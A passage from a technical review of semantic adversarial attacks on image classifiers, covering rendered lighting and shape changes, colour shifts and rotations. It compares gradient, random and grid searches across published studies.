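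In Blender, the scene attack succeeded on 22 of the 100 targets in 500 steps. The pixel attack succeeded on 66 in as many steps and on 93 after 1,200. The 500-step limit stopped many pixel attacks that would have worked with more steps, so it may have stopped some scene attacks too early as well.

Many of the scene attacks succeeded mainly by changing the object's colour. The search used only the model's output, without access to the question or the meaning of the answers, yet it found the property the answer depended on. Such changes can make the test unfair. If the question is how many red objects there are, and the attack turns a red object brown, the model's new answer may be right. Zeng and colleagues raised the penalty weight to 0.5 for this experiment, and on inspection they judged that the original answers still held. Colour changes to ordinary photographs raise the same problem,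 usually without a penalty this strict.

### Light and shape with exact derivatives

The renderer by Liu and colleagues computes its derivatives from a formula for how light falls on a matt surface. It describes the lighting as a sum of spherical harmonics, which are smooth patterns on a sphere, much as a sound can be described as a sum of sine waves. A few broad patterns give the overall direction and colour of the light, and finer ones add detail. The renderer uses 49 patterns for each of three colours, so 147 numbers describe the lighting. Leaving out still finer patterns keeps the light plausible, because natural light mostly varies gradually with direction.

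In this model, each pixel's value is the surface colour multiplied by a weighted sum of the lighting coefficients, and the weights depend only on which way the surface faces. The image is therefore linear in the lighting, so the renderer's lighting gradient stays accurate however much the lighting changes. If a lighting attack stays near its starting point, the cause has to be the classifier's response, the allowed range or the number of steps.

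Liu and colleagues limited how far an attack could change the lighting. In one experiment, each lighting parameter could move by at most 0.1, and gradient attacks fooled the classifier more often than random changes did. In a separate experiment, they used lighting attacks to produce training pictures and stopped each attack after 30 steps of 0.05, which allows a total movement of at most 1.5. They set this cap because a longer search could reach extreme conditions, such as turning the lights off. An attack normally needed fewer than ten steps, although the network became harder to fool as training went on.

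That experiment also shows that a local gradient search can be useful. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier in three ways and tested it on 500 real photographs of oranges under patterned light from a projector. Ordinary training gave 4.6% accuracy. Adding 100 renders under random lighting raised it to 40.4%, and adding 100 renders under attack lighting raised it to 65.8%. By the square-root rule from the previous section, a gradient step in 147 numbers can change a linear score about 12 times as much as a random step of the same size. The test covered one kind of object in one laboratory, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other objects or laboratories.

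Liu and colleagues then replaced the 147 numbers with a model of daylight that has only three, one for the haziness of the air and two for the sun's position. They still found failures but report that these were harder to find, which they attribute to the small number of parameters.

That explanation is plausible, since three small effects can't add up to much. But failures under natural daylight might also be rare, or they might lie in basins that the search never entered. Liu and colleagues give no success rate for the skylight attacks and did not compare them with a global search. Such a search would have taken little compute, since a grid with the sun's height and direction every 5° and ten levels of haze has only 13,680 points. If the grid contained many failures, the cause would be the search rather than the small number of parameters.

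### What the gradient misses at an outline

Changing an object's shape or position brings in a difficulty that lighting does not. Suppose an object covers a share c of a pixel and has brightness a there, while the background has brightness b. The pixel's value is c·a + (1 − c)·b. When a point v on the object moves, the pixel changes at the rate

c · ∂a/∂v + (a − b) · ∂c/∂v

The first term describes how the object's shading changes. The second describes how its outline moves across the pixel, covering or uncovering the background. If the object has brightness 0.8 and the background 0.2, and the outline advances by a tenth of a pixel, the second term adds 0.06 to the pixel's brightness even if the shading stays the same.

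Liu and colleagues' renderer computes only the shading term of the gradient. They argue that one can ignore changes in visibility when the perturbation is infinitesimal. They also treat each triangle as having one colour and drop the derivative of that colour. The gradient therefore misses how the boundary between a bus's dark windows and its bright side moves in the image, just as it misses how the bus's outline moves. Cast shadows have no gradient either, because the renderer doesn't draw them.

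The omission matters little for the attacks Liu and colleagues ran on shape. They moved the corners of a mesh, which they had subdivided until it had more than 10,000 corners. Moving a corner tilts the triangles around it, and in their formula the tilt equals the movement divided by the triangle's height. On a ball of radius 1 with 10,000 corners, the triangles are about 0.033 high. In the comparison with random changes, no corner could move by more than 0.002 along any axis. A movement of 0.002 at right angles to the surface tilts a triangle by about 3.5°, enough to change its shading, but it shifts the outline of a ball 200 pixels wide by at most a fifth of a pixel.

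Turning a whole object of the same size by 5° tilts its surface about as much as the mesh attack does, but points facing the camera slide sideways by nearly 9 pixels, more than 40 times as far. Windows, wheels and outlines move across the picture. A gradient that contains only shading ignores most of this movement and could point the search in the wrong direction at the first step. Liu and colleagues kept the camera and the object's pose fixed during their attacks. They name derivatives of visibility as future work that could lead to attacks on pose.

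Shapes made by these tiny movements also rarely fool the classifier from new views. Liu and colleagues attacked some views of an object and tested the result on other views. Lighting found with one view fooled the classifier on 29.4% of the other views, and lighting found with five views fooled it on 64.2%. For changes of shape, the figures were only 0.6% and 3.6%. A change in the light affects the object from every side, while small bumps alter the shading in one picture.

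### Dents that work from one viewpoint

*MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used a renderer that approximates the missing gradient at outlines. It too kept the camera and lights fixed, and either moved the corners of the mesh or changed the colours of its faces. When changing the shape, it penalised corners for moving differently from their neighbours, to discourage jagged surfaces.

Xiao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on renders of seven object categories, each under 72 combinations of camera and light, trying to get every render classified as each of the other six categories. Changing the shape succeeded in all cases on DenseNet and in 99.8% on Inception-v3. People who saw the altered pictures for two seconds and then had to choose between the true label and the target picked the true one 99.29% of the time.

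Each attack ran for up to 5,000 steps, in five rounds with different penalty weights. This was many more steps than in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, yet the changes stayed almost invisible. A small change was enough because thousands of corners could move, and the penalty discouraged larger changes.

Such a dent loses much of its effect when the camera moves. Xiao and colleagues optimised a shape for five views within a 15° range and tested it on 20 new views from the same range. It produced the target label 67% of the time. When the range was 60° wide, the figure fell to 28%. Optimising for 15 views instead of five raised these figures to 79% and 48%.

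Many of the failures also depended on the renderer. Xiao and colleagues rendered the dented objects again with Mitsuba, which models light more realistically, using the same camera position and lights. On average, the classifier still got about 60% of the pictures wrong, but it gave the intended wrong answer for very few. A search through an approximate renderer can find errors that disappear when a better renderer draws the same scene, so rendering each failure a second time is a useful check before counting it.

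### Five gradient steps against five samples

Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) also let the pose change in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*. They used Redner, which places extra samples along edges to estimate the outline term. Alcorn and colleagues searched over pose with a less exact renderer, which gave them noisy gradients.

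Their objects came from 12 ShapeNet categories, and the attacks changed the object's pose and the corners of its mesh. Changing the lighting did not affect accuracy, unlike in the experiments of Zeng and Liu and their colleagues, so they left lighting out. They tried three gradient attacks, each for five steps: signed steps, projected gradient steps, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that produces an error.

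For comparison, they drew five poses for each object and kept a misclassified one if there was one. They drew the poses either at random or from a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that covers a range more evenly than random draws. The table shows the remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean the search found more failures.

| Search | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 99.7% |
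| Signed gradient steps | 52.9% | 46.8% |
| Projected gradient steps | 65.7% | 61.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48.5% | 69.7% |
| Random, up to 17° each way | 83.0% | 74.9% |
| Halton, up to 17° each way | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| Random, up to 43° each way | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Halton, up to 43° each way | 27.4% | 38.3% |

Halton sampling over the wide range found the most failures for both networks. Jain and colleagues write that signed gradient steps did the most damage to ResNet-50, but their own figures are 38.3% for Halton sampling and 46.8% for signed steps, where lower means more damage. They also call sampling inefficient because it needs five trials to produce one failure. But each gradient attack also took five steps, and every step required a render and a backward pass through both the network and the renderer, so by that count sampling took less computation.

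The gradient attacks also had an advantage in this comparison, because they could move the mesh while the samplers changed only the pose. When Jain and colleagues restricted the attacks on VGG-16 to pose, accuracy fell to 54.3% under Carlini–Wagner, 61.5% under signed steps and 74.1% under projected steps. Plain random sampling lowered it to 58.2%, which made it more effective than signed or projected steps.

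For VGG-16, the signed attack turned the object by 0.15 radians, or about 8.6°, at each step. Five steps add up to 43°, the range of the wide sampling, so the attack could have reached most of the failures that the samplers found. The bound on pose therefore does not explain why the attack missed them. It may have followed the slope in an unhelpful direction, stopped at a local optimum or needed more than five steps. Against ResNet-50, the steps were three times as long, about 26° each, so the attack could turn the object much further than the samplers could but may also have skipped narrow failures. Jain and colleagues did not run finite differences from the same starting poses, which would have shown whether errors in the gradient contributed.

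The exact ranking still deserves some caution, because with only five points per object it is hard to see why Halton sampling did so much better than random sampling over the same range. The appendix describes the two in nearly the same words and says that both used Halton sampling. The comparison between wide and narrow sampling doesn't depend on this detail. For VGG-16, widening the range from 17° to 43° lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points with random draws and by 48 with Halton draws, so many failures lay outside the narrow range.

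In a survey, 30 people correctly identified the objects in a sample of the gradient attacks' pictures 98% of the time. This is evidence that those pictures are fair tests, but the survey did not include pictures from Halton sampling.

### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

More recent attacks often build the scene from photographs. A neural radiance field is a network that gives the colour and density of any point in a scene, and Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a large number of soft, partly transparent blobs. Both blend colours along each line of sight, which softens an object's outline and makes the gradient there usable and more accurate. But the gradient reflects only what lies within the width of the soft edge. If a bus would have to turn by 20° to uncover a lamp post, and the blur around its outline is two pixels wide, the post has no effect on the gradient at the starting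 pose.

Hull and colleagues describe how attackers have used these tools. Shahreza and Marcel (2023) optimised camera rotations in a radiance field to find views of a reconstructed face that a recognition system accepts as a particular person. Huang and colleagues (2024) used a radiance field to create altered objects, then checked whether the attack still worked in other renderers. Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) attacked motion estimation by adding rain or snow that moves consistently through a three-dimensional scene. Such an attack can change a large part of the picture, but its parameters describe thousands of particles, so it can combine many small effects, as a pixel attack does.

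In their survey, Hull and colleagues found only basic adjustments to lighting and cameras, such as changes to a lamp's brightness and position. They list variable shadows, lens distortion, focus and exposure among the conditions researchers have mostly left out. Several of these take only one or two numbers each to describe, so a tester could sample their whole range with an ordinary renderer before deciding whether gradient search is worth the effort.

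## Colour changes to photographs

A program can change the colours in a photograph without a renderer by applying a formula to every pixel, which leaves the objects' shape and position unchanged. Zeng and colleagues had to keep their colour changes to rendered objects almost invisible, but some attacks on photographs can turn an orange car green. The number of parameters ranges from one or two to tens of thousands or more, and largely determines whether a tester can search all the colours or needs a gradient.

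### One shift for the whole picture

Image files usually store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). The HSV system describes the same colour by hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on a colour wheel that runs from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. Saturation is the distance from grey, and value is the largest of the three RGB amounts. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, shift the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same two amounts:

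new hue = (hue + δ_H) mod 1
new saturation = saturation + δ_S, cut off at 0 and 1
new value = value

Hue runs from 0 to 1 here, so a shift of 1 is a full 360° turn, and "mod 1" wraps hues past the end of the scale around to its start.

An orange pixel with 0.8 red, 0.4 green and 0.2 blue has a hue of 20°, a saturation of 0.75 and a value of 0.8. A hue shift of 120° moves it to 140°, a green with 0.2 red, 0.8 green and 0.4 blue. Red changes by 0.6, about 19 times the usual limit of 8/255 for a pixel attack. The value is still 0.8, but the pixel looks brighter because the eye is more sensitive to green than to red. A grey pixel has no hue, so the shift does not change it.

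The same pixel shows why the gradient at the original colour gives little information about distant hues. Between 20° and 60°, only the amount of green changes, by 0.01 per degree. Red starts to fall after 60°, and blue starts to rise after 120°. For an object of this single colour, the gradient at the original colour therefore gives no information about how the classifier would react to a loss of red.

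Hosseini and Poovendran searched without a gradient. In each trial they drew a hue shift from the whole hue circle and a saturation shift from a range that began at zero and widened to ±1 over 1,000 trials. They stopped when the classifier's answer changed. The search could therefore reach any hue from the first trial, but it moved outwards from the original saturation only gradually.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The accuracy of a VGG16 classifier fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The accuracy of a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist pixel attacks fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so this training gave little protection.

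The first trial changes only the hue, and it made VGG16 misclassify just over 14% of the pictures. Hues are drawn uniformly, so those that cause failures must cover about 14% of the hue circle on average. If they covered 14% for every picture, 20 draws would find a failure 95% of the time. The first 100 trials draw hues that are on average 3.6° apart, but never shift the saturation by more than 0.1. Pictures that needed more than 100 trials therefore probably required a larger change in saturation.

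With two parameters, a tester can also search the whole range on a grid. Combining 72 hue shifts, spaced 5° apart, with 21 saturation shifts gives 1,512 pictures, not many more than the 1,000 random trials.

### Gradient steps around the hue circle

A gradient search can cover the same circle of hues. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) started the search at a random hue shift and took ten steps, each in the direction that raised the loss. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 50.9% when it changed only hue, and to 45.8% when it could also multiply the saturation by 0.7 to 1.3.

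This search is hardly local. Hsiung and colleagues' formula gives a step size of 45° for ten steps over a range of 360°, so four steps can take the search halfway round the circle. The search can also jump over a failure region narrower than 45°, or enter one and leave again. Hsiung and colleagues normally stopped at the first failure. They report that the success rate fell by about 2% when they let the attack continue, which they attribute to a complicated loss landscape.

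They also compared gradient search with a grid over five parameters (hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation). The gradient search used five starting points and ten steps for each parameter, or 250 steps in total. A grid with three values per parameter has 243 points, and one with ten values has 100,000. The gradient search fooled the classifier more often and with less computation. But a grid is a weak baseline in five dimensions, the two methods used different amounts of computation, and the experiment did not include random sampling. For hue alone, a 5° grid needs only 72 runs of the classifier.

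### A separate change for each colour

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduces ReColorAdv, an attack that looks for one function f to turn each colour c into a new colour f(c). All pixels of exactly the same red get the same new colour, wherever they are in the picture, but blues may change differently. The hue and saturation shift is a special case of such a function.

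The attack stores f only on a grid, because a separate entry for each of the 16.7 million colours in an ordinary image file would be unwieldy. With 25 levels each of red, green and blue, the grid has 15,625 points, and each point holds the three numbers of its new colour, for a total of 46,875 parameters. For a colour between grid points, the program blends the values at the eight surrounding points, giving nearer points more weight. In one dimension, if f adds 0.06 at one point and 0.02 at the next, a colour a quarter of the way from the first to the second gains 0.05.

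Two rules keep the change inconspicuous. No RGB amount may change by more than 0.1, and a penalty discourages neighbouring grid points from shifting differently, so that similar colours change in similar ways. The attack then solves

minimise max(margin, 0) + 0.05 · Σ ‖shift(g) − shift(g′)‖

where the margin is again the score for the true label minus the highest other score, and the sum runs over neighbouring grid points g and g′. (The formula in the paper subtracts the scores the other way round, which looks like a misprint, because minimising it would protect the true label.) The chain rule carries the slope from the classifier to each pixel and from the pixel to its eight grid points. The Adam optimiser takes 300 steps, and the attack keeps the best result.

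At a learning rate of 0.001, 300 steps in one direction could add up to about 0.3, so the bound of 0.1 is the tighter limit. Under that bound, the orange pixel from the earlier example can reach hues from 0° to 40°, but it can't become green. If the classifier fails only on green versions of the object, ReColorAdv can't find that failure however good its gradient is.

Within those limits, the attack can change colours in many ways. In most experiments Laidlaw and Feizi replaced RGB with CIELUV, a colour system in which equal distances look about equally different. That grid has 49,152 parameters, 16 times the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 picture. Many have no effect on a given picture, since its 1,024 pixels can depend on at most half of the grid points. But few pixels in a photograph have exactly the same colour, so the attack can change many of them almost separately. This makes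 it more like a pixel attack than a hue shift, and small changes can add up as they do in a pixel attack.

A grid search over the function is impossible. With even two choices for each of its 46,875 parameters, the number of combinations would have more than 14,000 digits.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 after different kinds of training. The pixel attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and the last column adds an attack that moves pixels slightly within the picture. TRADES is a training method designed to make models resist pixel attacks.

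| Training | No attack | Colour | Pixels | Colour and pixels | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against colour attacks | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Against pixel attacks | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 22.0% | 5.7% |

The colour attack alone is weaker than the pixel attack in every row, but combining them does more damage than either alone to all three models trained to resist attacks. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining a uniform change with pixel changes allows pictures that neither allows alone. Suppose two grey pixels both have brightness 0.8, a pixel attack can change each by up to 0.03, and a uniform change can darken the picture by a tenth. Darkening brings both pixels to 0.72, and a pixel change can then raise the first to 0.75. The pixel attack alone can't bring either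 pixel below 0.77, and the uniform change alone keeps them equal.

### Recolouring parts of a picture

*ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) returns to random search but restricts the colours to keep them believable. It divides the picture into regions, then leaves people unchanged, keeps plants between green and yellow, and keeps sky and water between green and blue. Other regions, such as walls and curtains, can take any colour. Each trial draws random shifts in two colour channels for the regions and leaves lightness unchanged. Early trials apply only a small fraction of each shift, and later trials apply more, until the classifier's prediction changes.

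On ImageNet, ColorFool changed a ResNet-50's prediction for 91.7% of the images. Without the natural colour ranges that keep its changes believable, it succeeded on 94.8%. The hue and saturation attack, which Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues reimplemented for the comparison, succeeded on 88.9%.

They also repeated ColorFool 500 times on each of 13 pictures. On pictures where every run succeeded, the attack usually needed few trials, and most runs on a given picture ended with the same wrong label. This is consistent with large failure regions that random draws hit easily. Starting with small changes may also have steered the runs towards the same nearby region.

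*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) uses gradients to recolour photographs. The method removes a photograph's colours, and a trained network then recolours it, guided by a few patches of the original colour called hints. The attack changes the hints and their locations by following the gradient through both the classifier and the colouring network. It has up to three parameters per pixel, about as many as a pixel attack, but the colouring network tends to give each object smooth colours.

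The attack made ResNet-50 give a chosen wrong label more than 99% of the time. In the recommended version, the largest change to any pixel value in a picture averaged 0.45, compared with about 0.05 for ordinary pixel attacks. A gradient search can therefore end far from the original colours, though part of that distance probably comes from the colouring network, which discards most of those colours before the search begins.

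Bhattad and colleagues also tried random shifts of hue and saturation to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label, and these succeeded only 1.2% of the time. A better search might not have helped, because two parameters produce a limited set of pictures, and even a complete sweep will fail if the classifier puts none of them in the chosen class. Hosseini and Poovendran reached 35.4% on CIFAR-10, where each image has only nine possible wrong labels.

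### Which searches reach distant colours

| Attack | Free parameters | Search | Colours it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 2 | Random | All hues, from grey to full saturation |
| Hue shift by gradient | 1 | Gradient from a random start | All hues |
| ColorFool | A few per picture | Random, from small to large changes | Natural ranges for some regions, any colour for others |
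| ReColorAdv | 46,875 or 49,152 | Gradient from the original colours | Within 0.1 of the original (RGB version) |
| Recolouring network | Up to 3 per pixel | Gradient through the network | No fixed limit |

Other attacks use intermediate designs. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes Adversarial Colour Enhancement, which adjusts colours along a line made of K straight pieces. The tester sets the number of parameters by choosing K. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) draws colours from a library of colour distributions and then fine-tunes them by gradient.

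The attacks in the table differ in much more than the search method, so the table can't show whether random or gradient search works better. On CIFAR-10, the five-parameter gradient attack by Hsiung and colleagues left a model trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues with 21.3% accuracy. The random search by Hosseini and Poovendran left a model trained in the same way with 8.4%. It changed only hue and saturation, but it could change saturation much further than the gradient attack and try up to 1,000 pictures.

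None of these studies compares gradient and random search on the same colour parameters with the same number of classifier runs. With two parameters, the comparison would take little compute. A tester could run the classifier once on each of the 1,512 shifted versions of a photograph and store the margins, which would show every failure wide enough for the grid to detect. The tester could then use the stored margins to trace a local search from the original colours and count how often it stopped before reaching a failure.

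### When a new colour changes the right answer

A large colour change can also change the true label. In a task that separates ripe from unripe tomatoes, a hue shift of 120° turns a red tomato green, so the correct label becomes "unripe". An attack that keeps the original label "ripe" would count the correct answer as a failure.

If people still call the tomato ripe at hue shifts between −20° and +30°, only shifts in that 50° range make a fair test, and a local search from the original colour can explore most of them. People recognise a car in any colour, so all 360° of hue shifts are fair, leaving much more for a global search to find.

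Hosseini and Poovendran defend their test with the finding that people name objects by shape more than by colour. Two results support the test for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a classifier on grey versions of the pictures, and it reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with 92.2% in colour. When Hosseini and Poovendran trained VGG16 on shifted pictures as well as originals, it kept 69.1% accuracy under their attack, which would be impossible if the shifts usually erased the class.

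ImageNet is a harder case because colour helps to separate some of its classes, such as lemons and oranges. Hsiung and colleagues trained a model on their own attacks, and its accuracy under the hue attack was 51.0%, compared with 50.9% for the ordinary model. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable because the new colour suggests another class. But the training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 60.0%, so the two scores under attack don't show whether those errors are unavoidable.

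A colour change can look natural and still change what a photograph shows. Bhattad and colleagues measured how uncertain the colouring network was about each part of a picture, and steered large changes towards the uncertain parts. This keeps roads grey but lets umbrellas change colour. But a network that has seen both red and green tomatoes would also be uncertain about a tomato's colour, so the attack could turn a ripe tomato into a natural-looking unripe one. ColorFool doesn't prevent this either, because it has no special colour range for fruit.

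Their user study also tested whether the altered pictures looked realistic, not whether people could still tell what they showed. People saw an altered picture beside the original for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered picture 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. One of the paper's examples is clearly a fair failure. The attack turns a grey road blue, and the classifier labels the picture a tench, a kind of fish, although the car on the road is easy to see.

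A fair failure may still be unlikely to occur in use. *CARBEN* (2022) suggests that a filter on the camera lens could shift hue and saturation, but a real filter tints the whole picture towards one colour and can't turn red into green and green into blue at the same time.

Recent tests have begun to address the label problem and to cover newer models. *SCOOTER* (2025) asks people, screened for colour blindness, to judge pictures from several colour attacks on ResNet-50, including the hue and saturation shift. *ColorBench* (2025) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It shifts the hue of part or all of the picture by 90°, 180° or 270° and checks whether the answers stay consistent.

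Those three shifts test distant colours directly but leave wide gaps. If a model failed on a single 30° stretch of the hue circle at a random position, there would be a one-in-four chance that one of the shifts landed in it.

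## Rotated and shifted photographs

Rotating and shifting a photograph takes only three numbers, so a tester can search them with a grid, at random or by gradient. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2017), in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, compared all three searches on the same classifiers and range of parameters, a direct comparison missing from the work on colour. They revised the paper in 2019 as *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, and most of the figures below come from that version.

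Rotating a photograph has the same effect as rolling the camera about its line of sight, so one of the three parameters is a camera angle. These attacks never reveal new sides of the object, as turning it in depth would.

### How a rotated picture gets its slope

If we measure positions from the centre of the picture, a rotation by θ and a shift by (δu, δv) move the pixel at (u, v) to

u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu
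v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. The shift limit was 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits) and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They filled the gaps at the edges with black pixels.

For each pixel of the new picture, the program finds the matching position in the original. That position usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the four pixels around it using bilinear interpolation, which gives nearer pixels more weight. Suppose the position is 11.66 pixels along a row, where pixel 11 has a brightness of 0.2 and pixel 12 has 0.9. The blend is 0.34 × 0.2 + 0.66 × 0.9 = 0.662. If the position moves slightly to the right, the brightness rises at a rate of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 per pixel.

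This slope is exact for the blended picture, and the chain rule can use it to compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to θ, δu and δv. But the slope depends only on the pixels right next to the position. A dark line at pixel 14 doesn't affect it, even though a shift of three pixels would reach that line.

The slope is useful over an even smaller range of angles in large pictures. The corner of an ImageNet picture 299 pixels wide is about 211 pixels from the centre, so a rotation of 1° moves it by 3.7 pixels. The slope at the corner describes only the effect of a rotation of about a quarter of a degree, which moves the corner by about one pixel.

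### Ten random guesses against 200 gradient steps

The gradient attack started from a random rotation and shift and took 200 steps of projected gradient ascent, each 1% of the parameter's range. The worst-of-10 attack drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift and kept the most damaging one. The grid attack tried every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, which gave 775 versions of each picture.

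The table shows the accuracy that remained on classifiers with standard training. It also includes a single random draw.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random draw | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 points | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

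Ten random draws beat 200 gradient steps on all three datasets, with far less computation. Each gradient step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. By that estimate, the gradient attack used about as much computation as 600 forward passes, which is nearly as much as the full grid.

The single random draw is the most informative comparison because every gradient run began with one. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy after 200 gradient steps was almost the same as after a single random draw. The CIFAR-10 result was slightly worse for the attacker, which may be due to chance or to the attack keeping its last point instead of its best. The steps clearly helped only on MNIST.

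Combining rotations and shifts causes more failures than using either alone. On MNIST, the grid search reduced accuracy to 70.98% with rotations alone, 89.80% with shifts alone, and 26.02% with both. At least a third of the test images are therefore misclassified only when rotated and shifted together.

The failures seem to be fair ones, since people easily recognise a photograph tilted by 30°. But a rotation can push part of the object out of the frame. To test whether this caused the failures, Engstrom and colleagues put the pictures on a larger black background, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new models on them. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet, so lost content was not the main cause.

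### What stopped the gradient runs

Neither the bound on the parameters nor the number of steps can explain the difference. All the attacks searched the same range. If 1% of the range means 1% of the full 60°, each step turns the picture by 0.6°, and 200 steps in one direction cover 120°. Later work that followed these settings used steps of 0.3°, so 200 steps would cover 60°. On either reading, a run that took full steps in one direction could have reached the furthest allowed angle from any starting angle.

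Engstrom and colleagues say gradient search gets stuck because of the shape of the loss. They plotted the loss against rotation and left–right shift for four random pictures from each dataset and found many low local maxima. A search that climbs one of these stops there, with the picture still classified correctly. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found maxima of nearly equal height in pixel space. Engstrom's plots leave out vertical shifts, so some of the peaks may not be true local maxima, because a vertical shift could still increase the loss.

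On MNIST they found fewer local maxima but large flat areas. Cross-entropy loss is almost flat wherever the classifier is very confident. If the probability of the right digit falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, the loss rises only from 0.0001 to 0.001. A search with fixed-length steps can follow such a slight slope, but one whose steps shrink with the slope barely moves. A simple remedy to test would be minimizing the margin between raw scores instead of maximizing the loss, since the margin doesn't level off in the same way.

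Interpolation may add to the problem. Shifting a photograph by half a pixel averages neighbouring pixels and blurs it slightly, while shifting it by a whole pixel leaves it sharp. If the classifier reacts to blur, its loss will rise and fall with every pixel of movement, which can stop a search that takes small steps.

Interpolation can't be the whole explanation. The same attack was much more effective on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist pixel attacks, leaving 33.24% accuracy, compared with 58.33% for one random draw. The interpolation was identical, so the difference must come from the classifier. Training against pixel attacks probably gives a smoother loss. Even so, ten random draws lowered accuracy further, to 19.38%, and the grid lowered it to 6.02%.

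Engstrom and colleagues also marked the angles at which the classifier got each of 50 ImageNet pictures wrong. These angles often formed several separate groups. The classifier might get a picture wrong at −22° and again between 9° and 14°, but right in between. Such gaps alone do not trap a search, since a run that starts between two failures could find one on either side.

### Would restarts have closed the gap?

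Each gradient run had one random start. In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues wrote that they planned to try random restarts and stronger gradient methods.

Ten restarts would certainly have helped, because they include ten random draws. If the attack kept the best point it visited, it would do at least as well on average as worst-of-10, which would bring CIFAR-10 accuracy down to about 20%. But the ten starting points alone would account for that result, without the 2,000 gradient steps. To show that the gradient helps, restarts would have to beat random sampling with the same amount of computation. Single-run results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet give little reason to expect that. MNIST is more promising, since the gradient steps found extra failures there.

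Each further restart also finds fewer new failures. On ImageNet, one random draw turned about 17% of the correct answers wrong. If every picture were equally vulnerable, ten draws would have reduced accuracy to about 12%, but it was still 47.83%. Pictures vary in how much of the range fools the model. Engstrom and colleagues report that most have few fooling transformations, while a sizeable minority fail on 20% of the grid or more. Ten draws have an 89% chance of finding a failure that fills 20% of the range, but only a 10% chance of finding one that fills 1%.

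Restarting descent could still be worthwhile for those harder pictures if small failures had wide basins. But the basins can't be very wide on average, because single runs would then have found more failures than single draws.

### Other tests of the same three parameters

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, also found the gradient attack weak. One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers was 91.8% accurate on unaltered pictures, 89.9% under the gradient attack and 69.7% under the 775-point grid.

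This comparison favours the grid, because the classifier had trained against the same kind of gradient attack. During training, that attack took five steps of 0.3° from a random start, so it could turn a picture at most 1.5° from there. If the test used the same settings, this short range would explain much of the attack's weakness. It can't explain the weakness of the 200-step attack by Engstrom and colleagues.

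Yang and colleagues also checked whether a grid of 775 points was fine enough. On three CIFAR-10 classifiers, a grid of 7,500 points lowered accuracy by a further 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. The coarser grid therefore gets close to the worst case for small pictures, but it may miss more on ImageNet, where neighbouring shifts are 12 pixels apart.

A search without gradients can also fall short. In a student project, *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) tested a simple evolution strategy on MNIST. It starts from the unaltered picture and draws each new combination of transformations from a bell curve centred on the one that has been hardest for the classifier so far. If the new combination is harder, it becomes the centre and the curve widens by a factor of 1.5; otherwise, the curve narrows by the fourth root of that factor. One success and four failures leave the width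 unchanged, so the search keeps to a success rate of about one in five.

A standard classifier kept 37.6% accuracy against ten draws from the strategy, compared with 27.2% against ten uniform random draws and 0% against the grid. Barbany Mayor suggests that the worst transformations tend to lie near the edges of the range, where few draws from a bell curve fall. This fits the idea that a search that stays near the centre misses failures, whether or not it uses gradients.

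The experiment may have had a fault, though, because the strategy still left 37.9% with 100 draws instead of ten. The program was supposed to reset the width of the curve whenever it became small, so most of the 90 extra draws should have landed far apart and found more failures.

The MNIST figures also depend heavily on the network. Grid search reduced accuracy to 26.02% in the revised paper by Engstrom and colleagues, but to 0.01% in their 2017 version, which used a different network. In both versions, grid search found many more failures than the gradient attack.

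Barbany Mayor then added three parameters, one for slanting the picture and two for stretching it. Ten random draws now reduced accuracy to 0.16%, and 100 draws reduced it to zero. The extra parameters made failures easier to find, but a grid with five values for each new parameter would need 96,875 points per picture.

### Dividing the range into boxes

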